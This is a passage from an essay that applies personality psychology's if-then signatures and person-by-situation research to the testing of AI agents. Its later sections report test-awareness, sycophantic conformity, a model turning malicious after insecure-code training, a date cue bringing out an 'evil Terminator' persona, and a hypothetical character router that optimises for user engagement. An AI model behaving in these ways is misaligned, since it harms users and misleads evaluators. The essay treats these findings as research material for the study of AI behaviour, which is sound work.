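| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All four averages in the first column are significantly above zero, but in the second column the averages for whining and prosocial talk are not. Physical aggression has no figure in the first column because only one child was physically aggressive after praise all summer, which left almost no spread in the rates to standardize against.

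The test is more demanding with only the three negative situations, because stability across all five could have arisen if some children simply reacted badly to unpleasant events and others to pleasant ones. The stability figures for verbal aggression and compliance are just as high in this test, so children must also have responded in their own stable ways to teasing, warnings and punishment. Whining loses most of its stability, which suggests that the children's whining patterns mainly reflected a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant situations.

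### How far to trust the result

Five situations are very few for a correlation. With five unrelated pairs of numbers, chance produces a correlation of 0.49 or higher about one time in five, so we can learn almost nothing about Child 28 from his. Chance produces 0.89 or higher about one time in fifty, so among fifty children with no signature, we would expect about one to have a correlation as high as Child 9's. Correlations over three situations are even less reliable, and exceed 0.90 by chance about one time in seven.

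The averages are much more reliable than the individual figures. In a group of fifty children without signatures, the average stability over five situations would have a standard error of about 0.07, so an average of 0.47 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that some of these children had stable patterns, but only weak evidence about which ones did. The same average could arise if nearly all the children had moderately stable patterns, or if half had very stable ones and the rest had none.

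The correlation of 0.47 between the two samples is also modest, considering how much observation it took. It means that roughly half of the variation in the shape of a profile recurs and the rest is chance. If each sample contained half of a child's record, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a profile from the full record at 0.64 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for prosocial talk. Most psychologists would want higher reliability before drawing conclusions about one child, and few will ever get 167 hours of observation.

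The children were also unusual because their families had sent them to a program for problems with aggression. They probably behaved aggressively more often than other children would have, which gave the observers more acts to count. They may also have differed more from one another in which situations provoked them. Since the scores compare each child with the rest of the camp, a score of 0 means average for that camp. The same boy might have a different profile if a researcher compared him with children at an ordinary school, for instance if his quick temper with adults was rare at the camp but common at the school.

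Some evidence comes from a more ordinary group, the 63 students in the college study that Mischel had run with Peake. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed that study's records of conscientiousness. Profile stability averaged nearly 0.5 among students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious or unconscientious, but was negligible among those who saw themselves as inconsistent. Mischel and Shoda conclude that people's sense of their own consistency may rest on a real regularity, even though it had not matched their consistency across situations.

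This makes it unlikely that only troubled children have stable profiles, but it also suggests that many people don't have them, at least for conscientiousness. *Idiographic Traits*, an article on personality structures unique to individuals, similarly reports that these structures are stable over time in some people but not all.

Another difficulty is that both samples of a child's behavior came from the same summer. If one peer did most of the teasing, or one strict counselor gave most of the warnings, a child's profile might reflect those relationships. It would then be stable during camp but change when the child went home. Mischel and Shoda meant their situations to be general enough to apply elsewhere, but only observations in a second setting could show that a child's profile stayed the same there.

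### Separating shape from level

Profile stability says nothing about level, since two profiles can correlate perfectly when one is far above the other. For this reason it can't tell us how much of someone's behavior comes from the pattern and how much from the average. Another method estimates both. Psychologists call the part of behavior that depends on the particular combination of individual and situation the individual-by-situation interaction. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, defines it as

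$$I_{ij} = X_{ij} - P_i - S_j + M$$

where $X_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score in situation $j$, $P_i$ the person's average over all situations, $S_j$ the situation's average over all people, and $M$ the average of everything. Adding $M$ is necessary because the two subtractions each remove it once.

Lakey gives invented anxiety ratings for three people in three situations. The interactions, worked out from the formula, are in brackets.

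| | Giving a speech | First date | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 (0.9) | 5 (−1.8) | 9 (0.9) | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 (0.9) | 7 (1.2) | 5 (−2.1) | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 (−1.8) | 6 (0.6) | 8 (1.2) | 5.3 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Lakey describes Person 1 as highly anxious at funerals but not when giving speeches, which is a fair reading of Person 1's raw scores of 9 and 6. But funerals make most of this group anxious and speeches do not. After the subtractions, Person 1's response to a speech is exactly as unusual as her response to a funeral. It is easy to misread a signature from raw scores, even in a table with nine numbers.

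Lakey's formula resembles Mischel and Shoda's, except that they also divide by the spread in each situation, which gives every situation equal weight. In Lakey's, the situations where people differ most have the most influence.

Researchers can then calculate what share of the total variance is due to people's averages, situations' averages and interactions. Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt did this in the 1960s with a questionnaire that asked how anxious people would feel in specific circumstances, such as speaking to a large group or receiving a police summons. Across 22 samples, interactions accounted for 17% of the variance, people's averages for 8% and situations' averages for 7%. For the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), each of the three sources accounted for about 12% in one study of Dutch and Italian students. Another study,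 which also used reports by the students' peers, found about 20% for interactions, 20% for people and 12% for situations.

Interactions were thus at least as important as people's averages in all three studies. But much of this evidence consists of self-reports, which can differ greatly from objective measures. In one experiment that Lakey reviews, each person in a group of four played a computer war game with each of the other three in turn. When the players rated their own performance, 74% of the variance depended on the particular pairing of player and teammate, and 23% on the player's general skill. When performance was measured objectively, the pairing accounted for 35% and general skill for 63%. People apparently thought that their teammates affected their play much more than they did.

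An interaction measured once also includes the effects of anything unusual about that occasion. If Person 1 had a bad week before the funeral, the formula counts her extra anxiety as part of her response to funerals. Separating the lasting part from the accidental part requires measuring the same person in the same kind of situation again, which the two samples at the camp allowed.

### Contingencies in daily life

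The camp study treated situations as separate boxes. Many features of situations come in degrees, however, and then one can ask how steeply a person's behavior changes as the feature gets stronger. In a paper on situation-based contingencies in 2007, Fleeson used reports from people's daily lives to study such relationships, for example whether someone becomes more outgoing as the people around them become friendlier. He found that behavior did follow features of the situation, and that people differed in how closely it did so. For each person one can write

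$$Y_{it} = a_i + b_i F_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the behavior at moment $t$, $F_{it}$ the strength of the feature, and $a_i$ the person's level when the feature is at zero. The slope $b_i$ is the person's contingency. Most people have a positive slope for friendliness and sociability, so it is the difference between someone's slope and the average slope that is distinctive. Fleeson could thus account for part of the spread in his distributions of momentary states. Some of it came from people responding in regular ways to changing circumstances.

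*Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how reliable these slopes are. It combined five studies with a total of 952 participants and 32,052 reports from everyday life, an average of about 34 per person. Participants reported their momentary behavior and feelings on the Big Five and described their situation on eight dimensions, including how much duty, adversity or social contact it involved.

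People's slopes differed substantially, but the estimates had an average reliability of only 0.47, meaning that a little under half of the variance in estimated slopes reflected real differences between people and the rest was error. A slope is much harder to estimate than an average because it depends on how behavior changes with the feature, and someone whose situations are all similar provides very little information about that change. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require about four and a half times as many reports, or around 150 per person.

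Even if more reports made the measurement perfect, how someone responds to adversity now would be only a moderate guide to how that person responds a little later. Kuper and colleagues estimated the stability of the slopes over a short period, using a statistical model that removes measurement error, and the average was 0.43. If the slopes were measured both times with a reliability of 0.47, the observed correlation would be about 0.20 ($0.43 \times 0.47$). Fleeson's weekly averages, by comparison, correlated at around 0.9.

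The weekly averages draw on everything a person did that week, while each slope uses only the data on one feature, so this gap doesn't show that signatures are mostly imaginary. But the figures don't support the idea that signatures are fixed, either. The camp children's profiles were at most moderately stable over six weeks, and the adults' slopes suggest much the same about people outside a treatment program.

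Kuper and colleagues found that the slopes had only weak and inconsistent links with people's average behavior, questionnaire traits, happiness, and background characteristics. A personality test therefore can't be used to find out how someone responds to adversity. Unreliable measurement must have weakened these links somewhat, but it doesn't explain why they varied from study to study. The slopes were related to one another, and four broad factors described these relationships. One factor concerned how people's positive behaviors and feelings changed when a situation posed problems.

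It is somewhat unclear what such slopes measure, because the same person usually rates both the behavior and the situation. Someone in a bad mood may rate a meeting as hostile and themselves as irritable, whatever the meeting was like. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* distinguishes the situations people encounter from their interpretations of them. In its study of 1,596 people's daily lives, some links between perceived situations and behavior changed in strength, or even direction, depending on who people were with, where they were and what they were doing. Two people with different slopes may therefore respond differently to the same circumstances, or they may encounter different circumstances.

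### What an interaction is good for in prediction

Showing everyone the same situations deals with the second possibility. In *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024) did this in two online studies, with 622 and 818 participants, using 62 pictures and 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. They measured participants' Big Five traits and momentary Big Five states, along with the features of each situation. They had published their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to pick whichever result looked best.

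They distinguish four types of interaction, from the broadest to the most specific. The examples in the table are invented.

| What varies | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's response to each situation | Ana is more outgoing than one would expect in a certain video of a train journey | Large |
| Each person's response to a named feature | Ana becomes much more outgoing the more social a situation is | Sizable |
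| How strongly a named trait shows in each situation | Extraverts stand out in a video of a party, but not in one of an office | Smaller |
| How far a named trait changes the response to a named feature | Extraverts respond more strongly than introverts to social situations | Very small |

The types are nested, and the last row is the part of the others that a psychologist could calculate from a questionnaire and a description of the situation, without having seen how the person behaves. Almost none of the large interaction in the first row could be calculated this way. If more of it could, signatures would have been convenient to use, because Ana's extraversion score and a rating of how social the party was would have been enough to work out how she, in particular, would respond to it.

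One possible explanation is that psychologists have the wrong list of traits and features. Mischel would probably agree, because he thinks that a person's responses depend on what a situation means to that person, and broad traits were not designed to capture that. Responses may also depend so much on each person's history that no short list will cover them. A woman may be tense on trains because she was once in an accident, and neuroticism questionnaires have no question about that. Some of the large interaction may also be chance, since passing changes in mood and attention affect someone's reaction to a single picture. This is less of a problem for the second row, where each person's slope is based on many situations. Kuper and colleagues cautiously conclude that the interactions are potentially important predictors but remain hard to explain through specific traits.

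Lakey thinks the field has stalled at about this point. He writes that, time and again, a few studies find a strong interaction for some behavior and nothing follows. Part of the reason is that a signature is a list of numbers, and it's not obvious how to correlate a list with anything. A trait, by contrast, gives each person one number, which a researcher can easily correlate with job performance or health.

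In Endler and Hunt's figures, 93% of the variance is left to explain within any one situation, because the situation's own average is the same for everybody and drops out. A perfect measure of how anxious someone is in general would account for 8 of those 93 points, so it would correlate at about 0.29 with that person's anxiety in the situation, which is close to the ceiling that Mischel noticed in 1968. Perfect knowledge of the person's pattern as well would raise the total to 25 points and the correlation to about 0.52. The second correlation is optimistic, because it assumes that the whole interaction would recur and that somebody has already measured how this person responds to this kind of situation.

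Because the pattern is measured imperfectly, it is sensible to use only part of it in a forecast. In his first sample, the invented boy with the quick temper was 0.4 standard deviations above normal on average and 2.0 above normal when an adult warned him, a difference of 1.6. If profiles at his camp had a stability of 0.47, about 47% of that difference should recur, so the best forecast for his reaction to warnings is $0.4 + 0.47 \times 1.6$, or about 1.15. In the original units, that is aggression after about 27% of warnings. The forecast would have been 19% using his average alone and 35% taking the first sample at face value.

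The calculation only works for kinds of situations in which somebody has observed the boy. If nobody has seen him lose a game, for example, his profile has no number to adjust, and his questionnaire scores would add almost nothing to a prediction of how his reaction differs from his usual level. The best available forecast is then how children normally react to losing, moved up or down by his average, which is what a trait psychologist would have predicted from the start.

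## What counts as a kind of situation

To predict how a boy will react to his next warning from an adult, a researcher first has to decide which earlier events were warnings. For example, the researcher has to decide whether a swimming instructor's shout belongs with a counselor's quiet reprimand. Sorting the same records differently will produce a different signature, or no signature at all.

### Places and psychological features

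Mischel and Shoda object to sorting situations by place or activity, as Newcomb and others had done, because even a perfectly stable response to woodworking or the dining hall would be little help in predicting behavior elsewhere. For example, knowing that a boy fights in the camp dining hall doesn't help a teacher predict when he will fight at school. But if the boy fights when other children tease him, and most of the teasing happens at meals, the teacher knows to watch for teasing at school, because teasing is a psychological feature of a situation that can occur in many places.

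To find such features, the camp researchers picked children who were clear examples of certain kinds of behavior and asked other children and staff to tell them "everything about [child], so I will know him as well as you do". They taped the answers and pulled out the phrases that limited a statement to certain circumstances, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Using cluster analysis, which groups similar items, they found two main features in these phrases: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose examples of each combination that came up often, in many places, and that observers could record as they happened. They chose two examples of unpleasant encounters with adults, warnings and time out, so there were five situations instead of four.

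Mischel and Shoda warn that if a feature matters to the researcher but not to the people studied, the resulting pattern will be unstable and meaningless. Low profile stability can therefore mean either that individuals have no signature or that the researcher chose the wrong features. Either could explain the camp children's unstable patterns of whining.

*Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016) distinguishes between cues, characteristics and classes. Cues are things anyone could measure, such as the number of people in a room. Characteristics are the meanings people give to cues, and classes are groups of situations with similar cues or characteristics. Cues can change while characteristics stay the same. Someone who plans dinner while walking home from the gym passes through three places but may be in one psychological situation throughout. The same cue can also mean different things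 to different people. Mischel and Shoda mention an adolescent who takes milk spilled on him in a cafeteria line as teasing, where someone else might see an accident.

Tests of AI models often use named situations. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire after telling them they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a restaurant, or had gone through one of six life events, such as a divorce. The model gets only a few words in a prompt, and it's unclear which features of a real bar, such as noise, alcohol and company, come with them, if any. Zhao and colleagues sorted their agent logs into 12 tasks, including dialogue, software engineering and research. These are much closer to what agents do, but one software task can contain a vague request, a failing test and an irreversible command, and an average over the task mixes the agent's responses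 to all three.

Named situations are easier to identify than psychological features, since nobody disputes whether a task was a coding task. Whether a user was criticizing the agent is a matter of judgment, so a tester who uses psychological features has to write down how to recognize each one.

### The eight DIAMONDS dimensions

Psychologists have tried to list the characteristics of situations that matter most to people. The best-known list is DIAMONDS, named for its eight dimensions (the O is the second letter of "positivity"). According to *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies*, researchers derived it from the Riverside Situational Q-sort, a set of 89 descriptions of everyday situations. They used factor analysis, a method for finding ratings that rise and fall together. The questions below paraphrase Rauthmann and Sherman's, and the examples for agents are invented.

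| Dimension | Question | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Is there work to do? | Almost any task |
| Intellect | Does it call for deep thought? | Tracing a rare bug |
| Adversity | Is someone under threat? | A user blames the agent for an outage |
| Mating | Is it erotically charged? | A user flirts with the agent |
| Positivity | Is it enjoyable? | A user jokes during an easy task |
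| Negativity | Could it turn unpleasant? | A deadline is near and the tests still fail |
| Deception | Is there reason for mistrust? | A web page contains hidden instructions |
| Sociality | Is there a chance to build a relationship? | A user comes back every day to talk |

According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, rival lists of situation characteristics largely overlap, and a comparison found six recurring dimensions. There is no accepted list of cues or classes. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* cites research in which situations with similar characteristics brought out similar behavior regardless of their cues, as we would expect if characteristics are the right basis for sorting situations.

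Trait measurement also needs a list of kinds of situations, because an average over many situations means little unless we specify which ones. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) point out that a trait is supposed to hold over a representative range of situations, and that a taxonomy could supply a standard set for any trait test to cover.

As it stands, DIAMONDS is a poor list for agents. Nearly every situation an agent meets is high on duty and very few are high on mating, so these two dimensions barely distinguish situations. No dimension covers permission or whether an act can be undone, although agents A and B, the two that maintain a company's code, differ in exactly these respects.

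### Situational strength

Some situations leave little room for individual differences. Cautious and daring drivers all stop at a red light, but they respond differently to a yellow one. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation and the yellow light a weak one. *Understanding the Relationship between Situational Strength and Burnout* lists four factors that make a situation strong: clear cues about what to do, cues that agree with one another, limits on freedom of action, and important consequences. The strong situation hypothesis predicts that personality will affect behavior less in strong situations.

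The best evidence comes from studies of job performance. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* describes a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in occupations with strong situations, such as operating nuclear equipment, than in those with weak ones, such as writing poetry. A later meta-analysis found the same for all of the Big Five traits. These studies compare different people in different occupations, so something about the jobs other than situational strength may explain part of the difference.

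There is also a statistical reason to expect the effect. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to test items that are so easy or so hard that nearly everyone gets them right or wrong. Suppose three agents ask permission in 20%, 50% and 80% of runs when their instructions are vague, and in 97%, 98% and 99% when their instructions tell them to ask. With 50 runs per agent, chance shifts the rates under vague instructions by around six or seven points, so the 30-point differences are easy to see. It shifts the rates under explicit instructions by about two points, which is more than the one-point differences between them.

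In *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), four models acted as a bank's assistant in a simulation. All four handled every identity verification case correctly under each of five harnesses, so those cases could not be used to tell the models apart. A tester looking for signatures should therefore include situations in which sensible agents might differ. The tester should still run some strong situations, because an agent that deletes files after being plainly told to ask first is very unusual, and its owner would want to know.

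### The triviality objection

A signature is supposed to be stable, but for a language model some stability comes free. Once training is over, a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are fixed. If the software also always picks the most likely next word instead of sampling at random, the model is simply a function:

$$y = f(x)$$

Without random sampling, a model always gives the same response $y$ to the same prompt $x$, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. A tester who gives the model a hundred prompts today and the same hundred tomorrow will get identical profiles, with a correlation of 1. Random sampling makes little difference, because each prompt then has a fixed probability of each response, which the tester can estimate with enough runs.

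This stability has nothing to do with character. A program could turn each prompt into a number by a fixed calculation and ask for permission whenever the number is odd. Ten such programs, each using a different calculation, would have perfectly stable and distinct patterns over the hundred prompts. They would pass the test for distinctiveness and stability without responding to anything in the prompts that a person would recognize.

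The difficulty hardly arises with people, who never meet exactly the same situation twice. No two occasions of teasing at the camp were alike, so a stable profile already meant that a child's response had carried over from some occasions to others. When a model gets an identical prompt again and responds the same way, that doesn't show that its response carries over to different prompts.

The reply is to require the same of models. A signature must carry over to situations of the same kind that the tester did not use to work out the pattern. The tester sorts the prompts into kinds, splits each kind into two halves with no prompt in common, and compares the profiles from the two halves. If each half has 20 prompts of each kind, the odd-number programs will ask for permission on about half of them in every kind, give or take 11 percentage points. Chance determines which kinds score high in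 each half, so the correlation between the halves will average about zero.

Compared with ordinary agents, one of these programs would still have a stable profile. It would ask less often than they do about deleting files and more often about reading them, because only the ordinary agents treat the two differently. This description is true and would correctly predict how the program compares with the others on new prompts. But it reflects only the fact that the program ignores the content of the prompts, and the hundred perfectly stable responses add nothing to the description.

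The tester must also choose the kinds of situation before looking at the results. Otherwise "prompts that give an odd number" would count as a kind, and the program would have a perfect signature after all.

### Keywords and meanings

Suppose one model asks for permission whenever a request contains the word "delete", and another asks whenever a request would destroy data. If every destructive request in a test uses the word "delete" and no harmless request does, both models will pass, however many new prompts of this sort they see, and the tester will credit both with caution about destroying data. The tester can tell them apart only by including destructive requests that avoid the word or harmless requests that use it. The last column of this invented example gives the rates for a third model that responds somewhat to both the word and the destruction of data.

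| Request | Keyword model | Meaning model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer table | Asks | Asks | 90% |
| Write a help page on how to delete an account | Asks | Does not ask | 40% |
| Overwrite the customer table with this empty file | Does not ask | Asks | 60% |
| Sort the customer table by date | Does not ask | Does not ask | 10% |

The mixed model averages 75% on destructive requests and 25% on harmless ones, so the act makes a difference of 50 points. It averages 65% on requests with the word and 35% on those without it, a difference of 30 points. A tester who used only the first and last rows would have found a difference of 80 points and attributed all of it to caution.

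The reply to the triviality objection therefore succeeds in ruling out the odd-number programs' responses to individual prompts. It doesn't rule out the keyword model, which has a real signature, but for a kind of situation the tester did not have in mind. If a signature carries over to new prompts, the model is responding to something those prompts share. The tester has to vary the shared features separately to find out which one it is, or the keyword model's owner may not learn the difference until someone asks it to overwrite a table.

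### Rival explanations of conformity

The same problem arises with famous psychology experiments, which appear in models' training data. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges which of three lines matches another, after several people secretly working with the experimenter have given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. An August 2026 preprint describes a rerun with language models, in which scripted participants gave the wrong answer before the model's turn. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of 120 trials when the prompt announced a replication of Asch's experiment, but never when the prompt presented the same task as routine. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

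A model that goes along with the group might be giving in to social pressure, recognizing the experiment and doing what a subject is supposed to do, or repeating answers it has memorized from accounts of Asch's work. Social pressure looks like a weak explanation for such an easy judgment, because the pressure was just as great in the routine version, where gpt-oss-120B never conformed. To test for memorization, the experimenters replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. Conformity in the announced version fell to 39%, so memorized details may explain some of the effect but probably not all of it. Recognition fits the results best, although the words "conformity experiment" may also work as a plain instruction to conform. Announcing a different experiment while giving the model Asch's task would help separate recognition from instruction, but the experimenters have not yet tried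 it.

The results support the signature "if the prompt announces a conformity experiment, then the model gives in". A tester who had used only the announced version might instead have written "if everyone else disagrees, then the model gives in", and expected the model to yield easily in a group of other agents.

### Candidate features for agents

The camp researchers' method would also work well for agents. A tester could collect what users and developers write about an agent, pick out the phrases that begin with "when" or "if", and group them. Until somebody does this, any list is partly guesswork. The five features below are reasonable candidates because each affects whether an agent should act or ask first.

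| Feature | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instruction | Put one sentence in the user's message, the company's standing instructions, or a file the agent opens | The wording and the task |
| Whether permission is clear | Include a rule that allows the act, one that forbids it, or one on another subject | The length and position of the rule |
| Whether the task is failing | Make the same test report success or failure | The code and the number of steps so far |
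| Whether the act can be undone | Say that a backup exists or that none does | The command and the files |
| Whether the agent takes the setting for a test | Use realistic or obviously made-up names and data | The task and what is at stake |

The last feature is harder to vary than the others because it is a characteristic, not a cue. A tester can change the names in a file but can't directly change what the agent takes them to mean. The agent may recognize a test despite realistic data or miss one despite crude data, so the tester also needs to check its messages and any written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the agent took the setting for real.

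Huyut's bank cases are a good model for other studies. In one set, customers want to withdraw from credit agreements they signed 5, 13, 14, 15 or 30 days ago, and the bank's rules allow 14 days. Each case has two wordings, so if the assistant is reacting to a particular phrase, its responses should differ between them. Huyut's test of pressure, however, combines two sources of it. The customer threatens to move their accounts, and the standing instructions say that the bank judges the assistant on satisfaction and sales. Pressure made little difference, but if it had made a large one, it would have been impossible to tell whether the threat or the instructions caused it.

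The credit cases also show that an agent's response to a feature doesn't always reflect how cautious it is. The models got about a third of these cases wrong under every harness, apparently because they miscounted the days. An agent that allows a late withdrawal by mistake may still be willing to follow the rule.

### Whether the harness belongs to the agent

The harness makes situations harder to classify because it determines what reaches the model. This includes how errors are reported, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes. Suppose a server refuses an agent access. One harness passes on the refusal word for word, while another reports only that a tool failed. The agent has been refused access in both cases, but the model has encountered that kind of situation only in the first.

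Huyut tested how much this matters by running each model on the same 156 cases under all five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Its rank among the four models fell from first to last. The harness made no detectable difference for another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash. Huyut concludes that a bank should validate the model and harness as a pair.

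Zhao and colleagues' method of subtracting each harness's average effect works well if each harness shifts every model by the same amount. If a harness helps one model and hurts another, some of its influence stays in the models' scores. Huyut's evidence for such differences is suggestive ($p = 0.07$). *Finding the Right Fit* reports that the best harness for four model families varied across the three benchmarks, while Kimi did best with the same one on all three.

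However, some apparent effects of a harness are due to chance. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two harnesses for Alibaba's Qwen on 570 cases, with three runs per case, and counts a case as a success if at least two runs succeed. The harnesses disagreed on 134 cases, or 23.5%, though their total successes differed by only 16. But if an agent succeeds half the time on a case, two sets of three runs will disagree half the time even with the same harness. If just under half of the cases were like this, chance alone would produce the 23.5% disagreement. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) controls for this by comparing a change of harness with a rerun of the same one. It finds real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, in directions that depend on the model.

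Whether the harness counts as part of the individual depends on who is asking. For a company that runs one agent, the standing instructions, the tools and any reviewer are the same in every situation, so they belong to the agent. Retrieved documents, error messages and the current contents of memory change as the agent works, so they belong to its situation. A developer who sells a model to many companies can't treat the standing instructions as fixed, because each customer writes its own. To claim a signature for the model itself, the developer would need to find the same pattern under several harnesses.

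## What produces a signature, and whether it amounts to character

An if-then signature records what an individual does in each kind of situation, but it doesn't explain why. Two boys may turn aggressive when an adult warns them, one because he takes the warning as an insult and the other because he expects to get away with it. A psychologist who knew each boy's reason could also predict how he would behave in situations where nobody had yet observed him.

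### The cognitive-affective system

Mischel and Shoda explain signatures by describing personality as a network of thoughts and feelings, which they call the cognitive-affective personality system. A feature of the situation activates some units, which excite or inhibit others until the activity reaches a plan and the person acts. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units connect. Because the active units change from moment to moment, a network whose connections stay much the same across situations can still produce very different acts.

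One of their examples is sensitivity to rejection, which Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman studied in intimate relationships. The table shows what happens in a rejection-sensitive man when his partner pays attention to someone else.

| Kind of unit | What it includes | In this man |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | How a person interprets events, other people and himself | "She doesn't love me" |
| Expectancies and beliefs | What he thinks will happen and what he can do about it | She will leave him |
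| Affects | Feelings and bodily reactions | Anger, resentment and anxiety |
| Goals and values | What he wants or wants to avoid | Not to need anyone, because a "real man" doesn't |
| Competencies and plans | What he knows how to do | Controlling and coercing her |

The activity doesn't always run in this order, and it can reinforce itself. Someone waiting for medical test results may notice a sign of danger and become anxious, and the anxiety makes them look for more signs.

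The same man may be more loving than most people when he is courting a woman who has not committed herself, or when his partner is about to leave. Mischel and Shoda argue that one network produces both the caring and the uncaring behavior, so it's a mistake to ask which is the real man. They suggest that both may even serve the same goal. His coercion also changes the situations he faces, by making his relationships unhappy and his partner more likely to reject him.

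The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because with five kinds of units and any number of connections, a psychologist can explain almost any pattern of behavior after the fact. To test an explanation, the psychologist has to measure the units separately, for example by asking men how strongly they expect rejection before observing how they react to it. Mischel and Shoda similarly recommend first mapping the thoughts and feelings that matter in one area of life, then finding out how these connect in particular people.

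### The simulation

Mischel and Shoda simulated a very simple network of this kind to show that it can generate signatures. Each of 100 simulated people had four units for thoughts and feelings and a fifth for friendly behavior. Each situation had two of six possible features, which makes 15 situations. Each feature excited or inhibited each of the four units, and a unit switched on if its total input was positive. Every active unit then raised or lowered the person's friendliness. Mischel and Shoda drew the strengths of all these effects at random for each person and kept them fixed, but added some chance variation to the behavior.

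In the published figures for one simulated person, the four units change friendliness by 0.20, −0.56, 1.07 and 0.55. The following results for three of the situations are calculated from those figures and leave out chance.

| Features present | Units switched on | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82 |
| 4 and 5 | 2, 3 and 4 | −0.56 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.06 |
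| 5 and 6 | 2 and 4 | −0.56 + 0.55 = −0.01 |

Mischel and Shoda put everyone through the 15 situations twice. Profile stability averaged 0.66 and was above 0.20 for 90 of the 100 people. This stability is to be expected, because the connections were fixed and the situations were identical both times. Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that its size depends on how much chance variation they added.

Some people were friendlier than others on average, although the network had no unit for friendliness as a trait. This happened because each unit has the same effect on behavior no matter which features switched it on, so someone in whom most units make friendly behavior more likely will be friendly nearly everywhere. A trait score can therefore describe a real and lasting difference between individuals even if nothing inside them corresponds to the trait.

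The simulated people were more consistent than real ones. A calculation from the published settings gives an average correlation of about 0.50 between their friendliness in two different situations. The same calculation gives a profile stability of about 0.69, close to the reported 0.66. Adding enough random variation to lower the 0.50 to the 0.14 that Newcomb found among his boys would also lower profile stability to about 0.11, far below the 0.47 for verbal aggression at Mischel and Shoda's camp. This comparison is rough because the two camp studies measured different behaviors, but it suggests that real children have stronger signatures, relative to their traits, than such a simple network can produce.

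### What could play this part in a model

A language model's weights are the obvious counterpart to the stable network of connections in Mischel and Shoda's theory. They stay fixed after training, while the activity inside the model changes with every prompt.

Researchers have also found candidates for the units. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe patterns of activity for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. Each pattern appears when a model processes text in which people show the trait, and adding the pattern to the model's activity makes the model show the trait too. For feelings, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotional content in a model's activity equally well before and after the training that turns the model into an assistant.

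A classifier shows that the model contains information about emotion, but the model may not use that information. Adding a pattern and seeing the behavior change is stronger evidence, because it shows that the pattern can influence what the model does, as a unit in the theory is supposed to. Neither result shows that the model feels anything.

### One character out of many

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic also have an explanation of where an assistant's character comes from. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in the text. In post-training, developers reward the responses they want, which selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Under this persona selection model, the best way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what the Assistant would do.

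Each training example then serves as evidence of who the Assistant is. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also say that it wants to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the model does not become broadly malicious. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that even training on stories about human characters can pass their traits on to the Assistant.

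On this account, the Assistant can vary from one context to another. *The persona selection model* states formally that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, some more probable than others, and that the context then raises the probability of some of them. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film.

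An if-then pattern can therefore arise in two ways. A single character may respond differently to different situations, as people do, or different situations may call up different characters. *R²A* (2026) separates the two in a formula, given here in simplified form:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ the act and $z$ a character. The first factor after the summation sign is the probability that situation $x$ evokes character $z$, and the second is the probability that $z$ then performs $y$.

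The overall rate at which an agent asks for permission can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing its decisions within the same run might. Suppose an agent asks before half of its deletions. If a single character decides afresh each time, the agent will ask both times in about 25% of runs with two deletions. If a careful character that asks 90% of the time appears in half the runs, and a careless one that asks 10% of the time appears in the other half, the agent will ask both times in 41% ($0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2$). The tester would need to hide the first decision from the model before it makes the second, since a single character might also repeat its first choice to be consistent.

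Developers may unintentionally widen the range of characters a model plays. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people who rate a model's responses in post-training disagree about what makes a good one, so the model gets contradictory evidence about who the Assistant is. It might then act like noticeably different characters in different contexts. This is plausible, but the disagreement could instead teach the model a single, bland character that offends no rater.

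Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. They consider a possible "router", a simple mechanism that learns in post-training which character to use when. If training rewards keeping users engaged, the router might switch characters until one holds the user's attention, although none has that aim. The agent would then have a signature that no character could account for.

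### Only a temperament

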